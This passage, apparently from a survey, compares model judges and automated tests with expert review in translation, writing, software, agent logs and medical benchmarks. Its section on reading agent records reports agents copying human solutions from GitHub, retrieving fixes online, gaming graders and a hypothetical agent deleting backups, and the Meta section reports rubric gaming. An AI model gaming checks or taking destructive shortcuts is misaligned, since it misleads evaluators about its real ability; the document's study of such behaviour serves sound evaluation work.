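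One remedy is to have the experts resolve their disagreements before anyone uses their annotations as a reference. In *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language* (2026), at least two specialists marked the errors in each of 60 machine translations of Galen, a physician who wrote in ancient Greek. They then met to discuss each disputed error until they agreed on its type and severity. Some of the Greek is corrupt or uncertain in meaning, so the specialists also had to decide how far to penalise a model for failing to translate it. Few projects would have the money or specialist time to do this for thousands of texts.

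Literary translation remains difficult to score automatically. *Hard to Translate, Harder to Detect* (2026), a study of meme translation, cites a review of seven studies that compared word-overlap metrics with the judgments of experts or readers on literary texts. The metrics and human judgments broadly agreed in only one of the seven. The study also cites evidence that model judges may penalise creative solutions, and that metrics which work without a reference translation give higher scores to literal translations of idioms. Such a metric might score a French translation of "it's raining cats and dogs" higher if it mentioned cats and dogs than if it used the French idiom, "it's raining ropes". Freitag and colleagues found a similar preference for literal wording among crowdworkers.

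### Models and people as error markers

Kasner and colleagues compared annotations by six language models with human annotations on three kinds of text. Crowdworkers who had passed a qualification test marked errors in short texts based on data, such as weather forecasts and football reports. For the other two kinds, the researchers used existing annotations. Professional translators had marked errors in translations, and experts had marked propaganda techniques in news articles.

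The models came closest to human levels of agreement when the annotators were crowdworkers. On the texts based on data, three of the six models mostly matched or exceeded the level of agreement between two crowdworkers. On propaganda, the experts' agreement with each other was 0.31 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and the best model's agreement with the experts was 0.16. The propaganda task also had 18 categories, compared with six in the data task, so expertise may not account for the whole gap.

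Kasner and colleagues then re-read 216 of the models' annotations without knowing which model had made them. They judged 49.5% fully correct, compared with 45.3% of the crowdworkers' annotations. The comparison probably understates the models' performance, because half of the models' annotations came from the propaganda task, which was hard for all the models, while all of the crowdworkers' came from the data task.

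The models and the crowdworkers often marked different things. Only 24% of the text in the models' correct annotations overlapped with a human annotation in the same category, rising to 51% when the category is ignored. The researchers had confirmed that these annotations were correct, so the models must have found real errors that the crowdworkers missed or classified differently.

Many of the models' mistakes were ones a careful person would be unlikely to make. Some models flagged rounded numbers as misleading, or treated a subjective phrase such as "long-lasting usage" as a factual error. One listed the wind speed as missing from the data when it was there. In a few cases a model marked a passage as faulty but praised it in the explanation. More detailed guidelines might stop models from flagging rounded numbers, but probably not from misreading the data.

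Annotating 1,000 texts cost about $500 with crowdworkers and $3.60 with o3-mini, one of the better models. At that price, a project could run a model over every text and pay people to check its annotations, as Kasner and colleagues recommend. All six models are now well behind the frontier, so the accuracy figures probably understate what current models can do.

### Finding rare poor summaries

A developer who wants to improve a good model needs to find its few bad outputs. *LLM-as-a-Judge Failures at Automating the Identification of Poor Quality Outputs* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether model judges can find them among summaries of news articles. Three developers of summarisation systems had rated each summary from 1 to 5 on four qualities, and their ratings served as the reference. A summary counted as poor on a quality if it scored 3 or less. The table compares GPT-4, one of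 the best judges in the study, with crowdworkers.

| Quality | Summaries rated poor by developers | GPT-4 precision | GPT-4 recall | Crowd precision | Crowd recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 41% | 79% | 48% | 46% | 22% |
| Consistency with the article | 10% | 65% | 71% | 8% | 17% |
| Fluency | 7% | 52% | 43% | 9% | 30% |
| Relevance | 21% | 44% | 69% | 24% | 17% |

The crowdworkers' verdicts were almost useless for identifying poor summaries. On consistency, 10% of the summaries were poor, so flagging at random would be right 10% of the time, while the crowdworkers were right 8% of the time when they flagged one. On the other three qualities, the crowdworkers beat random flagging by only a few percentage points.

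GPT-4 did much better, but it would still find fewer than 200 of the roughly 410 incoherent summaries in a set of 1,000 with these rates. A developer who looked only at the flagged summaries would think incoherence was half as common as it was. On relevance, GPT-4 found more of the poor summaries, but more than half of its flags were false alarms. It did particularly badly on short summaries and those copied directly from the article.

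Li and colleagues also read cases in which a single model disagreed with the developers but a panel of three strong models did not. Models often lowered the score for one quality because of a fault in another. They marked summaries down for coherence because of capital letters or contradictions with the article, while the developers judged coherence only by whether the sentences followed on from each other. Claude sometimes marked a summary as inconsistent with its article because the summary lacked a central theme. A developer who used these scores to decide what to fix might work on the structure of summaries when the real fault was a factual error.

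In about 5% of the fluency cases, the models correctly flagged spelling errors in the summaries that the developers had missed. The precision figures count these as false alarms, so GPT-4's true precision on fluency is probably somewhat higher than 52%.

Combining GPT-4, Claude and Llama 3 70B raised the F1 score for finding poor summaries two or three percentage points above that of the best single model, but a panel of three weaker models sometimes scored lower than its best member. The judges and the systems that wrote the summaries are old, so both the judges' recall and the share of poor summaries would be different today. Poor outputs are probably rarer now, which makes high precision harder to achieve.

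### What a judge needs to see

Some faults cannot be detected from the output alone. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) describe a user who asked the usual cost of adding a second storey to a house. The system retrieved three passages and replied that they did not contain enough information. Human annotators marked this as an error, because one passage gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot. A model judge given only the answer found nothing wrong in three attempts. When it was also given the passages, it flagged the answer and quoted the range.

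Using a more expensive judge did not make up for a missing source. Kumar and colleagues at the company Hosho tested three judges, the most expensive of which cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faulty items a judge flags and the share of sound items it leaves unflagged, so guessing scores 0.5. On one collection of texts, the judges scored between 0.57 and 0.59 without the source and between 0.78 and 0.80 with it. Providing only the part of the source most relevant to the answer, about a tenth of it, was nearly as useful as providing all of it.

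When a human expert has the source and an automated judge does not, comparing them is a poor test of expertise, because some of the human's advantage may come from having the source.

Evidence on reference texts is more mixed. In *RAVEL* (2026), trained annotators rated pieces of writing from 1 to 5, and a model judge picked the better of two pieces. With a high-quality reference, its choice matched the annotators' ratings on 88% to 92% of pairs, depending on the task. Without one, agreement fell to 56–72%. The lowest figure, for writing a complete piece from scratch, is close to chance. WMT's organisers reached a similar view about translation in 2025, in findings whose title includes the words "references still help" (cited in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, 2026).

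Kumar and colleagues found the opposite for news summaries. When the judge already had the article, adding a correct reference summary removed 82% of the gain in precision from the article. The difference may lie in the task. A reference helps a judge choose between two pieces by showing roughly what good writing looks like, but a judge looking for errors may treat any departure from the reference as a mistake, even though an article can have many good summaries. Kumar and colleagues found that a reference did help on questions with a single correct answer, where a departure usually is a mistake.

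### Meta's rubrics from expert writing

In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues at Meta (2026) compared model-written text with experts' own. They removed one section, such as the introduction, from published computer science papers and had a model write a replacement of about the same length. Model judges then compared the replacement with the original, with each pair presented in both orders. The writers and judges were Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

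The judges preferred the AI section in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons, depending on the writer and the judge. When a judge instead scored both versions against a rubric written by a model, the AI section scored higher every time.

The rubrics partly explain this. They tended to list the claims, methods and results that a section should convey, so a section that summarised the entire paper scored well. An expert writing an introduction leaves most of the results for later, and lost marks for omitting them. Mahmoud and colleagues found the same emphasis on inclusion in medical rubrics.

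To correct it, Li and colleagues at Meta derive rubrics from expert writing:

1. They collect passages by expert writers and have a model write a competing version of each.
2. A model generates rubrics, and another model revises the instructions for generating them until the expert versions score higher than the model's.
3. They train a writing model to score well on the new rubrics.
4. They look for remaining differences between the trained model and the experts, and repeat the process.

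In a trial with 13 papers, the human-written sections at first scored 4.2 points below the AI-written ones. After the researchers revised the rubrics several times, the human-written sections scored 2.76 points higher than the AI-written ones on papers held back from the revision process. Sections earned points under the final rubrics for selecting material and keeping to their purpose.

That reversal alone does not show that the new rubrics are better, because the researchers revised them until the human sections won. The same method could produce rubrics that reward any habit that distinguishes people from models, even if it does not improve the writing. In a further test, the human lead over GPT-5.6 was 1.39 points for papers the researchers classed as high-quality writing, but only 0.37 for low-quality ones. This is somewhat reassuring, because the lead should have been similar for both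 if the rubrics merely detected human authorship.

Meta first presented the work in September 2026 in a research post, *Towards RL for Superhuman Text: Unslopping AI*. According to Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026), Jason Weston, one of the researchers, announced on X that "we've solved the AI slop problem (!)". The human evidence for this claim is 38 blind comparisons between the trained model and the same model before training. The researchers preferred the trained model in 16 of the 18 comparisons that used sections of their own papers and in 19 of the 20 that used stories.

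Chance would rarely produce results this lopsided, so the training probably did improve the writing in the researchers' eyes. But the researchers made all 38 judgments themselves, and they knew what the training was meant to achieve and might have recognised its effects. They also never compared an AI section with the expert original, so they were assuming that the original was better in the cases where the model judges preferred the AI. That is plausible for well-written papers, but some of the replacements may have been improvements.

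The researchers' comments on the untrained model match the fault in the first rubrics. The model's sections were often miniature versions of the whole paper, with numerical results that weren't needed at that point. Its stories didn't follow the author's style and used weak similes, such as air that "hung over the table like a warm cloth".

Even the improved rubrics did not capture changes that a simple program could measure. After training, the average sentence in the model's stories had 27 words, compared with 17 in the human originals and 13 before training. The model also wrote about half as many paragraphs as the human authors. A reader would probably notice sentences so much longer than the author's, but the judge's rubric score rose from 2.8 to 8.2, on a scale where the human text scores 10. When the researchers added a program that rewarded human-like sentence lengths and punctuation,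 the average sentence length fell to 20 words and the rubric score stayed at 8.2.

The papers also showed signs of rubric gaming. After one round of training, the model scored 11.0 on the rubrics it had trained on, but its score on the next set of rubrics fell from 10.4 to 7.0. A second round, which included those rubrics, brought the score back to 10.4. Li and colleagues accept that the rubrics may still favour their own model and call the human checks preliminary.

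### Experienced writers and a learned score

*AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (2025) trained reward models to score writing quality and used one to pick the best of several revisions of a draft. Nine experienced writers preferred the model's choice 66% of the time, and 72.2% of the time when its scores for the alternatives differed by more than a point.

Guessing would produce 50%, so the score captured part of what the writers valued. They still disagreed with it in about a third of cases, and in more than a quarter even when it indicated a clear difference. Some of that disagreement could be a matter of taste, since graduate writing students in the study by Chakrabarty and colleagues agreed with each other only moderately. A publisher could reasonably use such a score to narrow twenty drafts to five, but an editor should still make the final choice.

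## Expert review and automated tests in software

Software allows a clearer comparison between experts and automated scores than translation or prose, because code either passes or fails a test suite, and a reviewer can read the same code and overrule the result. Programmers also have an established form of expert review. In an open-source project, whose code anyone can read, a contributor proposes a change as a pull request. A maintainer, one of the people responsible for the project, reads it and either merges it or asks for changes. Researchers can therefore ask whether a maintainer would merge the work of a coding agent, an AI system that edits files and runs commands on its own.

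### Fifteen submissions, none ready to merge

METR's *Research Update* of August 2025 reports a small comparison of this kind. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gave an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The projects' developers had taken between 20 minutes and four hours on each task, with an average of 1.3 hours. They had written tests for their solutions, which the agent did not see.

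The agent's code passed all the tests in 38% of attempts. METR's researchers then picked one attempt per task at random and had time to read 15 of them. Four of the 15 had passed every test, but the researchers judged that none could be merged without further work. They scored each attempt on five types of failure.

| Type of failure | Submissions that failed the tests (11) | Submissions that passed the tests (4) |
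|---|---|---|
| Core functionality missing or incorrect | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests for major components | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or below the project's standard | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting, style-check or data-type errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other quality problems, such as verbose or brittle code | 64% | 50% |

Submissions that passed the tests had better core functionality, as expected, but they had the other four types of failure about as often as submissions that did not pass. Only four submissions passed, so each one changes that group's rates by 25 percentage points, and the smaller differences in the table are not meaningful. The overall pattern is harder to dismiss because every submission had at least three of the five types of failure.

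One task was to write a function that extracts a section of text without splitting an emoji. The agent's version worked, and the 26 human-written tests were thorough enough to be convincing evidence of that. But it was longer than the human version, did not reuse an existing function that did part of the job, and lacked adequate tests or documentation. The researchers estimated that a person would need 15 minutes to fix these problems.

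The estimated repair time averaged 26 minutes for submissions that had passed the tests and 42 minutes for all 15. Twenty-six minutes is about a third of the time the developers had needed to do the tasks themselves, so the agent's work could still have saved time, although somebody would also have had to read it.

METR calls its estimates of repair time very rough. Its own researchers made the estimates and judged the submissions, and the projects' maintainers might have been more lenient or stricter. Both projects also have unusually high standards for documentation and testing, which many programmers don't need to meet. The agent's instructions included running the projects' style checks but nothing about documentation, so a better prompt might have prevented some of the failures.

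### Maintainers review 296 patches

In March 2026, METR published a larger study that asked maintainers this question. It used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues (bug reports and requests) from 12 open-source projects. A model reads an issue and writes a patch (a set of code changes), which counts as correct if it passes software tests.

Four maintainers from three of the projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 of the issues. The patches came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, the newest being Claude 4.5 Sonnet. The maintainers worked on GitHub, where they normally review code, and either accepted each patch or requested changes and gave a reason. METR did not tell them who had written which patch, but did tell them that the patches had passed automated tests. It also asked them to ignore missing tests, which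 favoured the models.

Maintainers can reject good work, so METR also needed to know how strict they were. It mixed in 47 patches that people had written for the same benchmark and that the projects had merged at the time. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by the human one:

adjusted score = share of the model's patches accepted / share of human patches accepted

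If the maintainers accepted 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted score is 34 / 68, or 50%. The test scores need no adjustment because all the human patches pass the tests.

The maintainers' acceptance rate was 34.9 percentage points below the models' test scores before adjusting for the maintainers' strictness, and 24.2 points below afterwards. These gaps imply that the average model scored roughly 57% on the tests and had a maintainer acceptance rate of roughly 23%, or about 33% after the adjustment. Even with the adjustment, about half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged.

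The adjustment is based on only 47 patches, so the true acceptance rate for human work could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 81%. That would put the adjusted gap between about 16 and 30 points. METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty. The gap is substantial across that range, but 24.2 points is a less precise estimate than it appears.

It is also unclear what the 68% measures. The maintainers considered the human patches 90% ready on average, so many of their objections to human work must have been small. Small objections don't seem to explain their rejections of AI work, however. When METR applied a more lenient standard, counting any patch that a maintainer considered more than 80% ready, the models still scored about half of what they scored on the tests.

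The maintainers gave three main reasons for rejecting patches that had passed the tests:

- The patch did not fix the issue, or the fix had bugs.
- It broke other code in the project.
- Its quality was too low, for example because it was verbose or ignored the project's conventions.

The news site The Decoder emphasises that many rejections involved basic functional errors and not just style. Those cases are the best evidence that the maintainers found real faults, because judging whether code works is less a matter of taste than judging whether it is too verbose. The maintainers' reasons for rejecting patches also show differences between models that the test scores don't. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found functional errors in more of its patches. Between Claude 4 Opus and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, most of the improvement was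 in code quality.

The gap appeared in all three projects, ranging from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest. One maintainer reviewed all the pytest patches, so the pytest figure may partly reflect that person's standards.

In its main figures, METR assumes that the maintainers would have rejected every patch that failed the tests. To check this, METR had them review 31 such patches, covering 27 issues. The tests had rejected a valid patch for only one issue, and correcting for that rate barely changed the results. But METR did not choose these patches at random, and 27 issues is a small enough sample that the true rate could be nearly one in five.

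METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. Each model had one attempt, while a human contributor normally revises a patch after a maintainer comments on it. METR expects that better prompts or feedback would solve many of the quality problems. It also notes that it tested only one benchmark, with one set-up for running the models, and that the review was not fully realistic. The issues were old, the maintainers could not run the projects' usual automatic checks, and they might have recognised human patches that were already in their code.

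METR also found, less firmly, that the maintainers' acceptance rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test scores. The difference was no longer statistically significant when METR included only models that had been the best of their time, so it is poor evidence that the gap is widening.

### Newer models and written merge criteria

In the closest follow-up with newer models, maintainers write down their standards instead of reading every patch. Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, recruited more than 20 maintainers to write 150 tasks from their own projects, with each task taking over 40 hours. Each maintainer lists the criteria a patch must meet before they would merge it (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing FrontierCode*). Software tests and a model judge then apply the criteria. A patch that fails any essential criterion scores zero. If it meets them all,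 other criteria, such as readability, add to its score.

In June 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 51.8% on all 150 tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 13.4% on the hardest 50. These scores suggest that code quality was still a problem for models released well after METR's study. They can't show whether the gap between test results and maintainers' judgements had narrowed, because the tasks differ from METR's and no maintainer read the patches. They are also out of date, since newer models have appeared and Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* reports that Cognition's leaderboard now uses version 2.0 of the benchmark.

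One FrontierCode task shows the kind of fault that maintainers care about and ordinary tests miss. The agent had to send all of a program's warnings through a new function. When a warning ran over several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 consistently sent only the first line through the function and printed the others directly. The user sees the same text, so a test that compares the output would pass. But if a programmer later changes the function to write warnings to a file, the file will contain only the first line of each warning.

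Once a maintainer has described such a fault, an automated judge can check every new patch for it. Lu and colleagues have each task's author act as a lazy or dishonest programmer and try to get a passing score with a bad solution, to find gaps in the criteria. Each author also writes a second valid solution that differs from their original one, to check that the criteria don't reject it.

### Tests that reject sound work

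Tests can also fail correct code. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, chosen because the o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team checked any flaw they reported.

The engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5%, the tests were too narrow and passed only solutions written in a particular way. One issue was a request for a program that draws diagrams of code to take account of type labels. The tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name that was not in the issue, so a sound solution that used any other name would fail. In 18.8%, the tests were too broad and checked for things that were not part of the task. One task described a single bug in a mathematical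 function, but its tests came from a pull request that had fixed three.

The engineers reviewed tasks that a model often failed, so the proportion of flawed tasks should be lower in the rest of the benchmark. Even if none of the other 362 tasks were flawed, about 16% of the benchmark would be, well above the rate of one in 27 issues in METR's check. The two figures measure different things, because the engineers judged whether a task's tests were flawed, while METR's maintainers judged whether particular failed patches were valid. If tests reject sound work more often than METR's check suggests, the true gap between the tests and the maintainers is somewhat smaller than METR reported.

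OpenAI recommended that developers switch to the SWE-Bench Pro benchmark, but withdrew that advice after a later audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the audit, in which an automated filter first flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken. AI agents then investigated each flagged task, with a researcher making the final decision, and five trained engineers separately reviewed each one. The agent-assisted review identified 200 broken tasks, and the engineers identified 249. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken.

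The two routes differed most on tests that check too little, which can let an incomplete solution pass. The engineers chose this as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% for the agents. A missing test is an omission, like the errors that every automated reviewer of psychology papers overlooked. OpenAI describes the agents' labels as conservative. The engineers may also have been too severe in some cases. They saw only tasks that the filter had flagged, so neither route could find flaws in the other 445.

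### Faults that reviewers merge

Maintainers also let faults through. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) followed 6,774 agent-written pull requests after projects merged them. The odds that one later needed a fix were 1.62 times the odds for human-written changes in the same projects. If 10% of the human changes needed a fix, for example, about 15% of the agents' would. The pull requests that later needed fixing looked much like the others when they were merged, so maintainers would have had little warning. Agents and people may have worked on different kinds of task, which could account for some of the difference.

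Reviewers can also accept tests that prove very little. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined changes in which agents tried to make software faster or more efficient. Only one in nine included a performance test, and in most of the merged changes, the tests the agent added also passed on the old code. For example, a test that checks only whether a function returns the right answer would pass on the old code, because the slow version returned the right answer too. FrontierCode checks for this problem automatically by running the agent's tests on the original code and requiring them to fail.

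### Reading an agent's record

Tests and maintainers normally judge the finished code, but an agent also leaves a record of the commands it ran, the pages it opened and often its reasoning. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, argue that this record can show three things that a pass or fail result hides. An agent may have passed by taking a shortcut or failed because of a fault in the benchmark. Its repeated failures may be due more to the software around the model than to the model's ability. It may do something dangerous on the way to a correct result. For example, an agent that deletes a customer's backups to free up space and then fixes the bug would pass every test of the fix.

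Cheating is the best documented of these. The US standards agency NIST points out that an agent that can run code has many unintended ways to reach a passing result. In their August 2025 study, METR's researchers checked by hand the submissions that had passed the automated tests and found that in several cases the agent had looked up the human solution on GitHub. They then read the other attempts at the same tasks, found a few more cases and excluded them all.

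OpenAI's engineers describe a less deliberate way for a model to pass tests. One task in SWE-bench Verified required a setting called "edit_only", which the issue did not clearly ask for. GPT-5.2 added it, and in its written reasoning the model recalled that the setting had appeared around that version of the software. It had evidently learned the answer in training. A reviewer could not have detected this from the code, because a programmer who guessed the name would have written the same thing.

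Such records take a person a long time to read, so several organisations now have models search them first. CAISI, a centre within NIST, built a search tool based on a language model and found that some agents in its own tests had obtained solutions or gamed the grader. The coding company Cursor had an agent audit attempts at SWE-Bench Pro and reported that Claude Opus 4.8 had retrieved the fix instead of working it out in 63% of its successful attempts. When Cursor blocked access to the internet and the project's history, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

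The drop in score is independent evidence that looking up answers had inflated it, but the drop is much smaller than one might expect from the 63%. If the model had been unable to solve any of the tasks for which it retrieved the fix, its score would have fallen to about 32%. The model could evidently solve most of them without help, so a record of copying does not prove that it lacked the ability to solve the task.

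Some benchmarks have changed their rules in response. Terminal-Bench, which tests agents on command-line tasks, now requires a full record of every passing attempt and gives a score of zero if the agent found the solution online. Human checks can also raise scores. On CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce the results of scientific papers, researchers corrected a few grading errors by hand after a run with Claude Opus 4.5 and then declared the benchmark solved.

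### Checking a model judge's critiques

Models that read agents' records also make mistakes. In *Counsel*, Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues (2026) had people check such models' judgements. The researchers recorded agents doing data analysis and customer service for a shop. Model judges then read each step, decided whether it contained an error and explained why.

Three data scientists, each with more than ten years' experience, reviewed the steps that the judges had flagged. They trained on written guidelines and practice records, then gave each critique one of three labels: "spot on", right about the location but poorly reasoned, or "should not have flagged". On 15 records that all three labelled, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.78, which is high for this kind of work. Each remaining record had one reviewer and took 20 to 30 minutes to label.

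| Judge | Steps flagged | Spot on | Right step, poor reasoning | Should not have flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, high reasoning effort | 430 | 58% | 26% | 16% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, low reasoning effort | 453 | 35% | 24% | 41% |
| Qwen3-235B | 248 | 60% | 27% | 13% |
| All | 1,131 | 49% | 26% | 25% |

About three-quarters of the flags pointed to a real error, but only half of the critiques also explained it correctly. As in an annotators' exam, a judge can reach the correct verdict for the wrong reason, which matters when a developer uses the critique to repair the agent. If an agent refunds the wrong order and the judge objects to its tone, the developer may change the tone and leave the refund error in place.

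Some of the false alarms may have come from the set-up. The judges had instructions to flag any unnecessary step, and they saw only what had happened before each step. The annotators could read the whole record, so they could see when an odd-looking step had turned out to be useful. All the judges were open-weight models, and stronger models would probably do better.

The annotators did not look for errors in steps that no judge had flagged, because that would have meant repeating the judges' entire task. The data set can therefore be used to measure a judge's precision but not its recall. GPT-OSS-120B with high effort correctly located 362 errors. Its recall would be about 90% if the agents made 400 errors in total and about 36% if they made 1,000, and the data are consistent with both.

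The judges' recall can be compared because they all read the same records, containing the same real errors. Qwen3 had the best precision but located only 216 errors, about 40% fewer than GPT-OSS-120B with high effort, so a developer who chose by precision alone would pick a judge that missed more errors.

Measuring recall requires reading the unflagged steps or planting errors in advance. In *CARGO*, Chhabra, Patel and Medrano (2026) planted errors in answers typical of a technical support agent. With their method, two model judges caught 50 and 49 of 50 answers that contradicted the facts of the customer's case. But recall was only 20% when the researchers had corrupted the procedure, for example by deleting a required step or reversing a condition. No people reviewed the same answers, so the study does not show whether a support specialist would have noticed the missing steps.

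## Experts and model judges in medicine and professional work

A test suite can't check whether a chatbot gave good advice about chest pain, so developers of medical benchmarks have doctors write criteria in advance, and a model judge applies them to each new reply. This costs far less than paying a doctor to read every reply, but the judge may misapply a criterion or miss a fault that no criterion covers, and a doctor who read the reply could catch either problem.

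### HealthBench

OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) contains 5,000 conversations about health. According to *Medmarks* (2026), a language model generated most of them, and physicians then wrote a separate rubric for each conversation. *ClinConsensus* (2026) reports 262 physicians and 48,562 criteria, with a median of 11 per conversation. The model under test answers the user's last message. According to HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025), GPT-4.1 then decides whether the answer meets each criterion, such as stating a necessary fact or avoiding technical jargon. The score is a weighted sum of these verdicts.

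When OpenAI compared GPT-4.1's verdicts with doctors' own, they agreed about as well as doctors agree with one another, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. In Rao and Callison-Burch's *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), five automated judges graded HealthBench replies that physicians had already labelled, and matched the physicians' majority verdict in 70% to 80% of cases. In Borgohain and Mariathas's analysis of HealthBench, two physicians agreed in 77.5% of cases. These later figures are consistent with OpenAI's result, but the comparison is rough because the samples differ.

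Graders with the same agreement rate can make mistakes that differ in seriousness. If physicians disagree mainly over borderline replies while a model judge errs on clear ones, both could show 77% agreement, but the judge would be much less safe to rely on. When most replies pass, a judge can also reach high agreement while missing failures.

The labels that Rao and Callison-Burch used also cover only HealthBench's consensus criteria, which are 34 general checks that several physicians validated, such as whether a reply refers an emergency to emergency care. Most HealthBench criteria instead apply to a single conversation. Rao and Callison-Burch add that OpenAI refined the criteria for its grader, so a judge might do worse on criteria without that refinement.

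### GDPval

OpenAI kept experts as the main judges in *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), its benchmark of professional work. The benchmark has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, including law, nursing and industrial engineering. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work, and a typical task would take an expert seven hours.

For 220 of the tasks, other professionals in the same occupation compared a model's work with an expert's. The files were not labelled with their source, but some models' work was recognisable. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, and Grok occasionally included its own name. Each comparison took more than an hour, and the professionals explained their choices in detail.

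OpenAI also trained an automated grader, based on GPT-5, to make these comparisons. A verdict counts as 1 if the model's work is better, 0 if the human's is better and 0.5 for a tie. For each comparison:

agreement = 1 − |expert's verdict − grader's verdict|

On average, the grader's agreement with the experts was 65.7%, and the experts' agreement with one another was 70.8%. This five-point gap is more significant than it looks, because a grader that called every comparison a tie would score at least 50%. The experts scored 20.8 points above that floor and the grader 15.7, about three-quarters as much.

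The grader agreed with experts most on the weakest models, whose work the experts could easily tell from a professional's and seldom preferred. It agreed less on work by OpenAI's more capable models, which OpenAI would most need it to grade. This may be because models tend to rate their own output more highly. The grader also could not reliably grade 12 of the 220 tasks, some of which required internet access. Patwardhan and colleagues recommend using human experts and do not consider the grader a full substitute.

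OpenAI grouped the experts' written reasons for their choices and found that GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting errors. For example, more than half of its PDFs contained stray black squares. The researchers then prompted the model to convert its files to images and inspect them. The squares disappeared, and the model's win rate rose by five percentage points.

Some later work on these tasks uses a model as the judge. *WorkFactory* (2026) reports scores on GDPval-AA, in which a model judge compares two submissions. The judge must cite evidence from both and must not accept a submission's claim that it is correct. These rules are sensible, but only comparing the judge's verdicts with those of professionals can show whether they are right.

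### Rubrics for users in distress

In October 2026, Scale Labs introduced DistressBench, which tests whether models give users the support they need in conversations about suicide and self-harm. Clinicians wrote its 718 conversations, which cover 23 subcategories, and licensed clinicians wrote the rubrics.

Conversations written by clinicians have an advantage over generated ones, because a person at risk may not say so directly. Mpathic, a company that advises AI developers, tested chatbots in long conversations with trained psychologists. Its co-founder told Axios that many systems handled explicit risk fairly well but almost all struggled with subtler signals (*AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues*, 2026). The advice also tended to get worse as conversations went on. Mpathic sells help with this problem, so it has an interest in the result.

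A clinician who writes a rubric for one conversation can name the subtle signal in it. A model judge then only has to check whether the reply responded to that signal, which is easier than detecting the signal unaided. But the rubric may reflect one clinician's outlook, since psychiatrists disagree widely about such replies even after training together.

Model judges need checking even when they use expert criteria. In *CounselBench* (2025), 100 mental health professionals made 2,000 evaluations of answers to patients' questions. Model judges systematically overrated the answers and overlooked safety concerns the professionals identified.

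### Where model judges do well

Model judges agree most with experts when the criteria are specific and factual. In *MKA* (2026), a test of AI agents on professional tasks, an automated judge agreed with human specialists on 96.2% of verdicts. Its kappa was 0.91, so the high rate was not just a result of most outputs passing. The rubric criteria include a computed value within a stated tolerance and a required field in a form.

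The specialists agreed with one another on 99.8% of verdicts, but the model judge's verdicts differed from a person's in 3.8% of cases, roughly twenty times as often as the specialists' differed from each other's. With 25 criteria per task, that is about one disputed verdict per output. This would rarely change a ranking of models, but it could matter a great deal if the disputed criterion concerned a drug dose.

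Models can also fill in a structured appraisal. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), experts and four models answered the same questionnaire about 24 papers on a virus that may cause breast cancer. Adding the answers of GPT-5 or GPT-5 Nano to those of three experts did not significantly change the level of agreement. Two Gemini models were too lenient about whether a paper met the criteria for causation. The models' most persistent weaknesses were appraising methods and finding contradictions within a paper, though the researchers could not directly compare the models' error rate with the experts'.

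In one result, a model judge seems to do better than people. *FinTrace* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2026) recorded 13 models using financial data tools to answer questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the records from 1 to 5, with access to reference material such as an example of a good approach. Six people, in three pairs, independently scored 90 items, 30 for each of three qualities. The last column of the table gives an estimate of how well a third person, as consistent as the other two, would agree with the average of their scores.

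| Quality | Two people with each other | Judge with the people's average | Third person with the average (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance of tool calls | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| Logical order of steps | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.98 |
| Final answer | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.64 |

On final answers, the judge's 0.72 and the people's 0.57 are not directly comparable, because the first is a weighted kappa and the second is Krippendorff's alpha. More importantly, the judge is compared with the average of two people, which is steadier than either person's score alone. If one annotator gives an answer 2 and the other gives it 4, they are two points apart, but a judge that gives it 3 matches their average exactly. Cao and colleagues make the same point about their result.

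The estimate treats the statistics as correlations. If two people agree at *r*, a third person should agree with their average at:

r / √((1 + r) / 2)

For final answers, this gives 0.567 / √(1.567 / 2), or about 0.64. The judge's agreement is still higher, but with only 30 items the difference could easily be chance. On the other two qualities, the judge agreed less with the average than the two people did with each other, even though comparison with an average should have raised its agreement.

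FinTrace offers better support for using a judge to rank models. When Cao and colleagues replaced Claude with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the judge, only two pairs of neighbouring models changed places. The scores changed more, with Claude Opus 4.6's average for correct answers falling from 2.65 to 1.93 out of 5, so readers need to know which judge produced a score to interpret it. The stable ranking is reassuring only if the two judges do not share the same errors.

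### Different judges, the same mistakes
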